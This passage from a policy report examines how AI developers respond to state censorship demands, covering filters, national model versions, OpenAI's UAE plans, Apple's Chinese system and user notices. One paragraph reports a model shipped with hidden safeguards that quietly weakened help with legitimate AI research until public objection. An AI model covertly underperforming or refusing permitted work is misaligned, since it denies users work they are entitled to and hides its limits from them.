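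A company can use a hosted filter to add extensive restrictions to a model that refuses little by itself, as QwQ shows. Naseh and colleagues note that outsiders can't examine how such hosted restrictions work. So a filter is better for users than a restriction in the weights only if the company limits who can change it, ties every entry to a written order, and lets somebody outside inspect the list. Without these safeguards, the filter protects people abroad but makes censorship at home more efficient. The Global Network Initiative's procedures would cover much of what is needed.

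The Taiwan experiment gives reason to doubt that having to retrain a model would do much to slow a ministry's demands. If a few dozen examples can restrict a subject, the main delay is the company's own testing and release schedule, and a restriction that generalises can grow without any further request from the ministry.

Logging is the more serious worry, because a filter that detects criticism of the king can produce a list of the people who wrote it. A refusal trained into the weights produces no such list by itself, and on a downloaded model only the user has to know about the request. The difference is smaller on a hosted service, where the provider receives every request either way and could search them later, though a filter makes that search unnecessary. A developer can reduce the danger by counting blocked requests without recording who sent them. If the law requires it to keep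 names, the filter may do more harm than a trained refusal, and leaving the market may be better than either.

### A separate national model

A developer can also train the restriction into a copy of its model and offer that copy only in the country concerned, so users elsewhere keep the original. OpenAI uses the same basic technique to fine-tune national versions of its models, though adapting a model to a country need not mean restricting political speech.

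Making a separate restricted version of a model for one country makes further restricted versions more likely. Once a company has the staff, tests and contracts for the first, a second costs less, and another government that hears about the first will ask why it can't have its own. The shared model remains unrestricted, but more people end up using a restricted one. A trained restriction is also imprecise and hard to see, so a filter would usually have been better for users in the country.

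No study in this literature measures whether one national version leads to others, so the size of this risk is a matter of judgment. A company can limit it by building a version only if the particular demand passes the three-part test, and by keeping the restricted weights private so that other governments and companies can't reuse them. A separate model is still better than restricting the shared one, but it isn't a good way to meet a demand that the company should have refused altogether.

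### Building on a model that another state has restricted

Many firms that never receive a state demand will still have to deal with the effects of one. Suppose a British publisher builds a history tutor on an open Chinese model and offers it in English and Chinese. China has made no demand of the publisher, but pupils using the tutor may get a state-approved account of 1989. Under the Guiding Principles, the publisher is responsible for finding out whether they do, because it chose the model and sells the answers.

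Its tests should cover the tasks the product will perform, in each language it supports. One of Frank's models, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused about a fifth of those in Chinese, so an English test would have missed the refusals. Censorship can also vary by task. Naseh and colleagues found none when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive texts. A translation firm may therefore face less risk from R1 than a tutoring firm, which couldn't rely on a test that only asked for summaries.

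Checking the facts in a model's answers is at least as important as counting its refusals. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) provides 90 questions about subjects censored in China and the facts a truthful answer should contain. It samples ten answers to each question, since a model may answer honestly once and evasively the next time. The publisher should also ask matched questions about other countries, to see whether the model is equally cautious about them. On *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models assist information operations, Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests involving factual criticism of China and 70% of the benign requests, so its caution was not specific to China. The benchmark attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models to censorship.

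Small tests can be badly misleading. Frank measured a gap of 88 percentage points between how Kimi K2 treated eight questions about China and eight matched ones, but the gap fell to 9 points with 32 of each. AI judges also reported two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did, so people who know the subject should check a sample of the AI judges' ratings.

If the publisher finds a restriction, it can choose another model, retrain this one or keep the tutor away from the affected subjects. If it retrains the model, it must repeat the factual tests, given what happened with R1 1776, and should disclose where the replacement answers came from. In every case, the publisher should then tell schools which model it uses, which subjects and languages it tested, what it found and what remains unfixed.

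A firm that rents a closed model is at a disadvantage because it can't compare the weights with the service around them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes the boundary between the two as opaque in such systems. The Oversight Board wants developers to give their business customers standardised documentation, such as the system cards that many already publish. A customer can ask the developer to list in it any restriction that a government requested, and can make the answer a term of the contract.

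## Can a developer comply in one country without restricting everyone?

A developer can keep a political restriction out of its shared model weights and still apply it to users in the country that demands it. Search engines and social networks have restricted content by country for about two decades, but this method suits them better than it suits AI models.

### Blocking one item in one country

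A search engine or social network first receives a legal request that identifies a particular page, post or video, usually by its web address. If the company decides to comply, it attaches a country label to that item in its database. Whenever someone tries to open the item, the software estimates where that person is, mostly from their internet address, and hides the item if the label covers their country. The item itself doesn't change, so if the company later wins an appeal, it restores access by deleting the label.

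Location estimates are imperfect. A person in Ankara who routes their connection through Germany appears to be in Germany, and a tourist in Istanbul gets the Turkish version. Courts do not always accept that some people will get around a country-level restriction. In autumn 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law did not oblige Google to remove search results worldwide after a successful removal request from someone in Europe. Days later, it ruled in a case that the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek had brought over an insulting Facebook post. It held that EU law did not stop a national court from ordering removal worldwide. The court also allowed orders against posts with an equivalent meaning, but only if Facebook could recognise them without assessing each one independently.

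### Why a model is harder to restrict by country

A chatbot writes a new answer to every request, so its developer has no existing post to label and needs a rule for requests that nobody has made yet. Suppose a law forbids insulting the king. One user asks for a limerick about him, another for a translation of a foreign editorial that contains an insult, and a law student for a summary of the judgment that sent someone to prison for repeating the insult. The developer has to decide in advance which of these requests the law covers. The filter then has to routinely make the kind of independent assessment that the European court would not require of Facebook.

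Small error rates also do more damage when a chatbot filters its answers. If it receives a million requests a day from one country, and 1,000 of them would lead to an unlawful answer, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 950 unlawful answers and 9,990 lawful ones. That is more than ten lawful answers lost for every unlawful one stopped. A social network that acts on individual complaints mostly avoids this problem, because somebody has already picked out the post.

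The filter will also miss things. Albergotti (2026) notes in the Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can get around their restrictions through conversation. A government that expects the filter to work as reliably as blocking a web page will be disappointed and may ask for a broader rule.

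The developer may not know where the user is. It can estimate the location of someone who uses its own app. But if a bank in Dubai rents the model and sends its customers' questions from a data centre in Ireland, the developer sees a request from Ireland. The bank then has to either pass on the customer's country or apply the restriction itself.

### OpenAI's rules for national versions

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) explains how the company adapts its models to individual countries. The policy is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want AI suited to their own languages, laws and institutions but can't build a leading model themselves. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum, a use that raises few concerns about political speech.

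The policy relies on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each rule has a level of authority. Only OpenAI can change the top-level rules, but its business customers and users can override lower-level ones. The lowest level, "guideline", covers matters such as style that a model can adjust to fit the context.

The October 2025 version opens with "red-line principles" for every use of OpenAI's models. The company promises not to let anyone use the models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation, or "eroding participation in civic processes". A chatbot that refused to help citizens with a lawful protest could arguably breach the last promise, although the phrase is vague enough for OpenAI to disagree.

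OpenAI makes further promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localisation should never override a rule above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI also commits to further transparency about significant changes to a model's behaviour, including those made because of local law, and especially those that could affect fundamental human rights.

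Under the February policy, localisation may affect a model's language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, OpenAI will state in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. It will also identify anything it adds.

### Does the legal exception swallow the rule?

The February policy repeats that localisation will not override the Spec's binding rules but leaves out the exception for legal compliance.

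Suppose a state bans criticism of its ruler, and a user there asks ChatGPT for the ruler's biography. OpenAI could leave out the passage about jailed critics and add a notice saying so. The remaining sentences would all be true, but the biography would be more flattering, which would change the balance of facts that OpenAI has promised to preserve. The notice would partly make up for this, because the reader would know to look elsewhere.

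If the law also required any account of those critics to call them terrorists, OpenAI should refuse under the February policy, because the addition changes the substance. It could comply under the exception in the Spec, which covers laws that dictate what to say as well as laws that require withholding information. The exception also isn't limited to laws that meet international standards. The February policy seems stricter, but OpenAI presents it as an application of the Spec, which contains the exception.

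Read literally, the exception overrides the promise about facts wherever a government is willing to pass a law. The red lines still apply because they have no exception for legal compliance, and the promise of transparency still applies because it expressly covers changes due to local law. The exception also does not cover informal pressure or a clause in a sales contract. OpenAI could fix most of the problem by limiting the exception to published laws and written orders, and by allowing it to justify only withholding information.

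The additional principles cover only OpenAI's consumer products, and that limit may matter more. OpenAI encourages its business customers to follow them but doesn't require it, partly because users can always turn to OpenAI's own products for a transparent experience. That is less reassuring in a country where ChatGPT itself has restrictions required by law, or to a civil servant who is allowed to use only the government's version at work.

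OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* adds a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. But it also explains that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which has separate layers for monitoring and enforcing policy. A political filter could be one of those layers. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a user who gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether a law, a policy or a fault caused it.

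### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had bought a stake in OpenAI the previous October.

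The report combines claims with quite different support:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is designing a fine-tuned version for the UAE government's use | OpenAI officials |
| The version will accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The UAE hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |
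| The global ChatGPT will stay available, with changes where Emirati law prohibits content and notices to users | Albergotti, describing OpenAI's plans without naming a source |

The claim about the monarchy's political line is the most serious and has the weakest support. One person described what the UAE hoped for, which may differ from what OpenAI agreed to build. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* repeats Semafor's claim, so it doesn't add corroboration. The fourth claim is easier to believe because it fits OpenAI's published policy.

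If the government's version does promote an official line, whether that is acceptable depends largely on who uses it. A state may reasonably want a tool that drafts officials' letters in line with its policies. But in a school or a public advice service, the same model would present the monarchy's views to citizens as neutral information. OpenAI would have trouble explaining why this was not the manipulation its red lines forbid.

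The partnership has since grown. In August 2026, OpenAI began running its models on computers inside the UAE for some business and education customers, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. Processing requests there does not directly affect what a model may say, but it could make those requests easier for Emirati authorities to obtain, which would matter if a filter recorded who had asked for what.

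In November, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi attended the signing of several agreements with OpenAI, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). One is a five-year agreement with G42's company Inception42 to expand the use of AI in government, business and education. The planned "AI-native" government so far consists of a single pilot, which helps officials check food imports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. Neither that article nor the interview with OpenAI's regional policy lead in WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026) mentions a fine-tuned ChatGPT or restrictions on speech, so it remains unclear whether the version Semafor described is in use.

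OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the UAE as the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, a programme it described as "rooted in democratic values". The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties, so OpenAI can't count on local institutions to correct a restriction that goes too far.

### Apple's separate system for China

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features in Apple's phones and computers, including tools that rewrite text and summarise notifications. China's Interim Measures apply to such services, so Apple could not simply switch on the version it offers elsewhere.

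China's internet regulator added Apple to its list of approved providers on 15 July 2026, two years after Apple introduced its iPhone AI features. The Business Times' *Apple gets approval for iPhone AI in China with Alibaba, Baidu*, a Bloomberg report, describes Alibaba's technology in the Chinese version as "a filter of sorts" that works with the government to approve continuing model updates. Baidu provides search services, as Google and OpenAI do in the American version. Hindustan Times' *Alibaba Qwen and Baidu* reports that the regulator cleared seven such services, including Samsung's, and that foreign companies need domestic partners.

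In August, Reuters reported that Apple had also trained its own model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support, according to PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market*. If so, Apple would control more of the system and be more directly responsible for any restriction in it.

Apple announced the launch on its Chinese website in early November, with a test version for iPhones from 4 November and a full release in December (Hüber, *Qwen-Chatbot*). The test reached iPads and Macs two weeks later, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*苹果 iPadOS / macOS 27.3 DP Beta 2 系统更新后*). The required update, iOS 27.3, was still being tested in late November (The News International, *Apple iOS 27.3 update*, 2026).

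The Chinese release of Apple Intelligence leaves out the redesigned Siri and Apple's image generator, according to TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen supports some functions, and users must agree before their device sends it any information, as Actualidad iPhone's *Apple Intelligence en China* explains. Users who decline Qwen would keep their drafts away from Alibaba's model, but presumably wouldn't remove restrictions from Apple's own.

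The arrangement protects people outside China, because a Canadian's iPhone does not have to use the model that Apple prepared for Chinese regulators. Its effect inside China is harder to judge. The writing tools work on people's own drafts, so a restriction could affect a letter of complaint as well as answers about history. If the government also has to approve each model update, it can ask for more restrictions each time.

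The test version runs on certain iPhones that Apple sells for the Chinese market. If the final version also depends on the phone rather than its location, a student who moves from Shanghai to Melbourne may still face the restrictions there.

Apple has already failed once to keep the two systems separate. Earlier in 2026, it accidentally enabled the features in mainland China for several hours without government approval. City News Service reported that Apple blamed a software glitch and said it had quickly fixed the problem.

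### How Bing's Chinese restrictions reached other countries

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has a version for mainland China that omits results the authorities prohibit. On 4 June 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, users in countries including the United States, Germany and Singapore got no results when they searched Bing for images of "tank man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989. Microsoft blamed an accidental human error and said it was fixing the problem. That explanation is plausible, but the error could only have happened if Microsoft already had a way to block the phrase.

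In May 2022, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published a study of the search terms that Bing suggests as a user types. Its researchers Jeffrey Knockel and Lotus Ruan tested large numbers of people's names and found that Bing withheld suggestions for Chinese party leaders, dissidents and others whose names are politically sensitive in China. Bing withheld them in English and Chinese, and for users in the United States and Canada. Among the withheld names, only those associated with erotic material formed a larger group, and a statistical test ruled out chance as the explanation for the political names. Microsoft said it had corrected a technical error.

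A missing suggestion does little harm by itself, since the user can type the whole name. But the restriction had also reached the Windows search box and DuckDuckGo, a separate search engine that uses Bing's suggestions. DuckDuckGo's users had not chosen Microsoft's service. A company that deploys another developer's model could pass a misdirected filter on to its users in the same way.

Microsoft could confirm that an image search was working by running it from another country. A model developer needs many more checks, because a filter meant for one country might affect answers abroad only when a request is phrased in certain ways. The developer would have to send the same political requests from several countries before and after every change to the filter, and compare the answers.

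### What local users gain and lose

The main argument for localised compliance is that people use a chatbot mostly for things no government objects to. OpenAI says about 60% of people aged 18 to 24 in the UAE use ChatGPT every week, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI has announced a new feature for UAE business users*. Many of them will want help with a contract, a job application or a mathematics problem. A narrow filter would still allow this, and people in other countries would lose nothing. A company that stays can also contest the next order, and its customers and contracts give it some leverage.

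But the number of harmless requests is a poor measure of the harm. Under the Guiding Principles, a company can't make up for restricting one person's rights by helping another person with homework. The few users who need a political answer may need it badly, for instance because the police have detained a relative for a post. Limiting the restriction to their country spares users elsewhere, but the company has still carried out the government's restriction, and the users it affects lose just as much.

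Albergotti suggests that people under strict censorship could use open models that run on their own devices without restrictions. If they can, a filter in ChatGPT harms them less, but OpenAI's claim that they need its filtered service is also weaker. Running these models requires some technical skill and a decent device, so students and engineers will benefit before most other people.

A foreign company may restrict political content as much as its local competitors do, or more. In a 2023 comparison of search services in China, Citizen Lab found that Baidu had more censorship rules than Bing, but that Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. One possible reason is that a foreign company knows less about what the authorities will tolerate, so it blocks more to be safe.

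As with separate national models, one concession can invite others. Once OpenAI has adapted ChatGPT to Emirati speech law, it can no longer tell another government that such changes are technically impossible. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ content, where ChatGPT might tell someone asking about gay rights that the request violates the law. But if OpenAI restricted only what a published law clearly covered, refused to add official views and disclosed both decisions, those limits would also set a precedent for the next government. A confidential agreement would leave the company with no public standard to cite.

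The scope of a restriction can also grow within one country. Officials can keep reporting examples the filter missed, and each correction will look minor compared with the restriction the company has already accepted.

### Conditions for tolerable local compliance

If a demand passes the three-part test, as a short and specific order against incitement can, applying it locally needs little further defence. A demand that fails the test but carries serious penalties is more difficult. Principle 23 expects a company in that position to honour human rights as far as circumstances allow. Local compliance could meet that standard under these conditions:

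- A binding written law or order leaves the company no lawful way to continue without the restriction. The company has contested it where it could and, as GNI recommends, reads it narrowly. Informal requests and the prospect of a contract do not qualify, because the company can decline them without breaking the law.
- The service withholds an answer and never replaces it with an official one. Someone who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, while someone who gets propaganda may have no reason to. The freedom to hold opinions also allows no exceptions.
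- The restriction stays out of the shared weights, and the company regularly tests from other countries whether it has spread. It also tests lawful requests inside the country to find out how many the filter wrongly blocks.
- Users learn that a legal restriction has affected the answer.
- The company does not keep or hand over records that connect people with blocked political requests.
- Before launch, the company decides which subjects it will not restrict, such as how to vote or find a lawyer after an arrest, and sets a date to review the filter. It publishes these limits where it safely can, so that it can't quietly move them under pressure.

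OpenAI's reported plan for the global ChatGPT in the UAE could meet these conditions if the company interprets "legal compliance" narrowly and its notices work. A version that promoted the monarchy's political line to the public would not meet them, even if a law required it. Apple's system spares most users elsewhere from Chinese restrictions, but China limits refusals, which makes it difficult for any provider there to avoid giving official accounts.

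A state can also make a condition for local compliance impossible to meet, for example by demanding the names of users whose requests the filter blocked. Complying is then no longer tolerable under the principles, no matter how many harmless questions the service still answers.

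## What should users and the public be told about political filtering?

A developer can disclose a political filter by notifying each affected user, publishing its policy on state demands, and regularly reporting how many demands it has received and complied with. Suppose a government orders a company to stop its chatbot from insulting the president. A user who asks for a satirical poem and gets a notice knows to look elsewhere or complain. A newspaper can read the policy before it builds a product on the company's model. Lawyers and researchers can use the reported numbers to see whether such orders are becoming more common.

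Ross (2026) explains in *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* that these disclosures are more useful together. A user who receives a notice can draw on the company's published figures in a lawsuit, and an advocacy group can interview people who received notices to learn what the figures mean in practice. Some companies told the Global Network Initiative that they rarely hear from civil society after publishing a report. But the Pakistani group Bolo Bhi regularly uses such reports in lawsuits against officials who misuse their power over technology companies.

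### What the Oversight Board recommends

In its July 2026 report, the Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publicly explain how they respond to government requests throughout a model's life, from training and fine-tuning to pre-release review and public use. It also recommends that companies publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law, and give business and government customers standardised documentation.

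Users should get a "clear and specific notice" that identifies the jurisdiction and the restriction. The report's summary applies this to legal restrictions, explicit company policies, formal government requests and informal pressure, but its closing chapter mentions only legal restrictions. The broader version is better because the narrower one would let a company avoid giving notice by obeying a minister's phone call before anyone issued an order.

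The Board wants companies to give notice when a restriction has influenced an answer, as well as when the model refuses. A biography would need a notice if a restriction led the model to leave out a president's jailed critics. A company can't always be sure why its model left something out, and Suzor allows for this by asking companies to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have "likely" influenced an answer.

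Customer documentation should name the demand and the subjects and languages it affects. It should also state whether the restriction is in the model's weights or in a filter, because a customer may be able to turn off a filter.

### Precedents from search engines and social networks

When Google opened its censored Chinese search engine in 2006, it added a notice in Chinese to each results page it had censored, explaining that some results were missing because of local laws, regulations and policies. Google cited this disclosure when it defended the service before the US Congress. But users couldn't tell from the notice which pages were missing or which authority was responsible.

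From May 2012, Google warned users in mainland China when a search term was likely to make the national firewall cut their connection, and suggested rewording the search. It dropped the warning that December. A company may therefore be unable or unwilling to maintain a notice even when it is useful.

Google also published the first transparency report by a technology company, in 2010. According to Ross, the report covered government demands for user data and content removal, and Google cited its commitment to the Global Network Initiative as one reason for publishing it.

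Meta's notices developed from a case in which it mistakenly removed an Instagram post that mentioned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. In its 2021 decision, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell users whether a post was removed at a government's request or for breaking Meta's own rules. Meta later added more detail to its notices about posts it restricts after a formal government report. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) reports that in the first three months of 2025, the company restricted more than 18 million items on Facebook and over 500,000 on Instagram because governments claimed that they broke local law. Meta says it notified users in nearly all of these cases.

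Meta's figures don't show how many posts it removes under its own rules after a government reports them, because it counts those removals together with those that followed ordinary users' reports. The Board had asked for separate numbers. Ross finds the same gap in most companies' reports and cites Farieha Aziz, who argued in 2020 that without separate figures nobody can determine how many requests regulators make. Companies reply that separating the figures would require them to rework their data systems, and that several people may report the same post.

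An AI developer could leave the same gap in its own reports if it retrained a model after an official's complaint and recorded the change as an ordinary policy improvement. It should count such complaints as state demands.

Social networks and chatbots also differ in who needs the notice. On a social network, the obvious recipient is the person who posted the restricted item. Under Ranking Digital Rights' *F8. User notification about content and account restriction*, a company should also notify anyone else who tries to open it. Chatbot users are more like these readers. They have usually published nothing, and they may never suspect that the service has withheld an answer.

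### What the six companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish counts of government demands, but these are mostly demands for information about users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests and 620 non-content requests for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 and 224 for the previous six months.

Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* defines a "content request" as a legal demand to hand over content such as users' prompts and the model's responses, so the term doesn't cover demands to change what the model writes. Anthropic received two such requests in the second half of 2025. The section on legal requests in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, also covers only demands for data.

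The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online companies to report binding orders from member states to act against illegal content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company received none in 2025. That figure doesn't include informal pressure or demands from governments outside the EU. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and its figures are in separate data files rather than in the overview.

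The Oversight Board notes that Google, Meta and X publish some information about government requests to remove content. Microsoft publishes a similar report that covers its search engine, Bing. The companies developed these reports for web pages, videos and posts.

| Company | What its reports count | Would they include a demand about a chatbot's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Demands for user data; in the EU, also orders against illegal content | Only a formal order in the EU |
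| Anthropic | Demands for user data; a separate EU report on content moderation | Only in the EU, for some features of Claude.ai |
| Google | Demands for user data and for content removal | Possibly, if Google treats it as a removal request |
| Microsoft | Demands for user data and for content removal | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Meta | Demands for user data and for content restriction | Possibly, on the same condition |
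| xAI | X's reports cover demands about the social network | Probably only for Grok's public posts on X |

The last column is inferred from the scope of the reports. A demand to change the model itself would probably not appear in any of them. Ross observes that transparency reports do not seem to record whether a government tried to change training data or guardrails, the safeguards that limit a model's answers. Readers therefore can't conclude from them that no government has tried. Several AI companies did not immediately reply to questions about the Board's study, according to the Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*.

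Adding a column to the existing reports would help, but the total number of orders could mislead, because one order to a developer may affect every answer about a president, while one to a social network may concern a single post. For each order, the developer should therefore publish the authority that issued it, its legal basis and subject, how the developer responded, and whether the developer changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter. If the restriction is in a filter, the developer can also report how many answers the filter blocked.

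Some restrictions would not appear even in this more detailed count. A company that restricted its model before launch to meet China's national standard could truthfully report that it had received no individual demands. Its published policy should list standing laws like this one and explain how it complies with them.

### A notice at the moment of refusal

Suppose that a communications ministry orders a company to block insults to the president and that the company is appealing. It could show users this notice:

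> We blocked an answer to your request because the Communications Ministry of [country] has ordered us to block insults to the president (order 114 of 3 March, under section 12 of the Communications Act). The order applies only in [country]. Our filter removed the model's answer and may have made a mistake. We have not stored your identity with this request. We are appealing the order. On our legal restrictions page, you can read the order, find out how to challenge it, or ask us to review this decision without giving your name. We reply within three days.

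The opening sentence makes clear that the service is withholding an answer. Without it, the user might conclude that the model knows nothing about the subject or that the company disapproves of the question.

The notice names the ministry so that users know who is responsible, as the Global Network Initiative's guidelines call for. Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *User Notification* adds that a notice should give the rule behind a restriction, the reason for it, and how and by when users can appeal. A lawyer can use the order number and the section of the law to check whether the ministry had the power to issue the order and whether the company applied it too broadly.

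The sentence about the country helps users detect spillover. Someone in Canada who receives this notice can tell that the filter has been applied in the wrong country and report it. The sentence about the filter shows users whether it blocked their question or an answer. A student who asked for a summary of a court judgment could then see that the model had produced one, and that the filter had probably misclassified a quotation as an insult.

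Anything the company tells users about its records has to be true. If the law requires the company to store the identities of people whose requests it blocks, the company must disclose this in its notice, preferably before anyone types a question. It should display a list of restricted subjects when a user opens the chatbot, so that nobody has to risk a forbidden request to learn what is restricted.

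The notice should not accuse the user of breaking the law. The company has only a filter's judgment, and that judgment may be wrong.

### Why the notice has to come from the software

A model can produce an explanation that sounds just like this notice, but it has no record of why the developer rewarded a particular refusal, so it only predicts a likely explanation. Users can't tell an invented policy, like those in the Oversight Board's tests, from a real one.

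When a filter blocks an answer, the software that serves the model can record which rule was applied and for which country, and display wording that the company's lawyers have checked. It can also send a code to any other product that uses the model, so that the product's deployer can show a notice in the user's language. The web already has such a code, 451, for pages that a server withholds for legal reasons. Its 2016 technical standard recommends that the accompanying message name whoever made the legal demand, the law involved, and the people and material it covers.

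Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a developer can add notices of this kind quickly, though the case involved no state demand or political speech. It had released Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that made the model less effective at helping people develop advanced language models, and users objected to the secrecy. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company changed course within days. Flagged requests would go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and software that calls the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal.

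*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's reason for having hidden the safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off. A government could make the same argument for hiding a political filter. The argument has some force for a lawful order against incitement, where a detailed notice might help people reword a call to violence. It is a poor argument for hiding a ban on criticising the president, because the people who get around that filter are exercising a right.

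It is much harder to notify users when the restriction is in the weights. The software receives only the model's answer, which doesn't show whether an evasive paragraph about the president comes from a state demand, censored training text or general caution. The company could use a second program to detect likely refusals on subjects it knows it has restricted, but that program would miss many slanted answers. It would be more honest to display a standing notice on those subjects, stating that the company trained the model to meet a particular country's rules. For downloaded models, the developer doesn't control the software and has to rely on the documentation it publishes with the weights.

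### Does visible censorship change what people do?

In her research review *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that people are more likely to withstand censorship if they know about it, have a reason to look for the missing information, and have the means to get it. Governments have therefore adopted methods that people are less likely to notice. Telling users about political filtering makes them aware of it, but does little to motivate them to look for the missing information or help them get it.

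Roberts and William Hobbs found an example of backlash against censorship in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). When China blocked Instagram in 2014, millions of Instagram users there got virtual private networks, which route a connection through another country. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had already blocked, and people who had shown little interest in politics began to read about it and follow activists.

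Those users had a strong motive to act because they had suddenly lost something they used every day. Someone whose chatbot has never discussed the president hasn't had that experience. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), a field experiment with university students in Beijing, Yuyu Chen and David Yang found that free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Temporarily encouraging them to read foreign news did, and the effect lasted. Even a clear notice may therefore change little for users who don't know what they are missing. A link to the order, or to a list of blocked subjects, might give some of them a reason to look for it.

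A notice could also frighten people. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the June 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. A person who sees the name of a security ministry beside a blocked request might stop asking about politics, especially if the notice doesn't explain what the company has recorded.

None of these studies involved a state-censored chatbot. The closest chatbot experiment, *Let Them Down Easy* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), concerned refusals in general. Its 480 participants judged different responses to requests that a model might decline, and reacted much less negatively to general information without the risky details than to a flat refusal. This gives companies a commercial reason to replace a political refusal with a vague, partial answer. Users may be happier with that answer, but they are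 also less likely to realise that anything is missing.

### When the law forbids a notice

Many government demands come with an order not to disclose them. Ross says that even without one, officials may threaten to prosecute a company for obstructing an investigation if it notifies a user. She describes the best practice as notifying users unless a legal order forbids it or one of a few exceptions applies, such as a risk of imminent harm.

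CDT (2022), a study by the US Center for Democracy and Technology, found that a few companies that host users' content notify them of legal demands to remove it, except when the law forbids notice, in narrow emergencies, or when notice would be futile or ineffective. An AI developer should be wary of the last exception, because the developer could call almost any notice futile in a country where users have no real chance of winning an appeal, even though users who were notified could still look for the answer elsewhere.

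A secrecy order rarely requires a company to end all disclosure. The company can contest the order, ask for an end date, and notify users when the order expires. It can also publish approximate totals of the demands it receives, after a delay. Anthropic does this for US national security requests for user data, reporting that it received between 0 and 99 in 2024. A similar range for secret demands to change a model would reveal little about any investigation. If that is illegal, the company can state in its general policy that some governments forbid it to disclose their demands. It should not attribute a refusal required by a government to its own policy, because that would mislead the user.

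Disclosure can also endanger employees. A ministry embarrassed by a published order may detain the company's local manager. The Global Network Initiative tells its members to apply its principles in ways that protect their staff's safety and liberty. A company can reduce the danger by omitting or delaying details, or by having its headquarters publish the order. It should consider the risk before it opens a local office, because afterwards the government can use the employees to keep the company silent.

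### When a notice exposes the user

A notice telling a user that a state order restricts their request can become evidence against them. If it appears in a saved conversation, a police officer who searches the user's phone will find both the request, such as one for a poem insulting the president, and the company's statement that an order prohibits it. The company should keep such notices out of saved conversations and let users delete the request immediately.

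The company's own records are a greater danger. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes "reverse searches", in which investigators start with a prompt and ask a company who entered it. In a US child-safety case, the government sought to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts the user had shared with an undercover agent. Abdalla considers that demand appropriately limited but warns that governments could misuse the technique. A log of blocked requests would make such a search trivial. The company should therefore count its notices without recording who received them, since what a government can obtain depends partly on what the company stores and whether it links that material to a user.

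### Disclosure does not justify a restriction

Meta's notification rate of nearly 100% is an improvement for its users, but it does not measure how many of the 18 million restrictions on Facebook were compatible with human rights. An AI developer could likewise show a perfect notice every time it blocked criticism of a president and still be carrying out an order that fails the three-part test. The company's openness might make its customers less likely to object, and other governments might conclude that they could get their own filters as long as users were notified.

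Ross warns that reporting requirements can produce "transparency theater" if outsiders can't use the information. For political filters, the most useful figures are probably how many demands the company refused, narrowed, challenged in court or obeyed in full, broken down by country. If a developer had received forty demands from one government and contested none, those figures would give users, journalists and investors grounds to ask why.

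## When should a developer withdraw, and what does withdrawal achieve?

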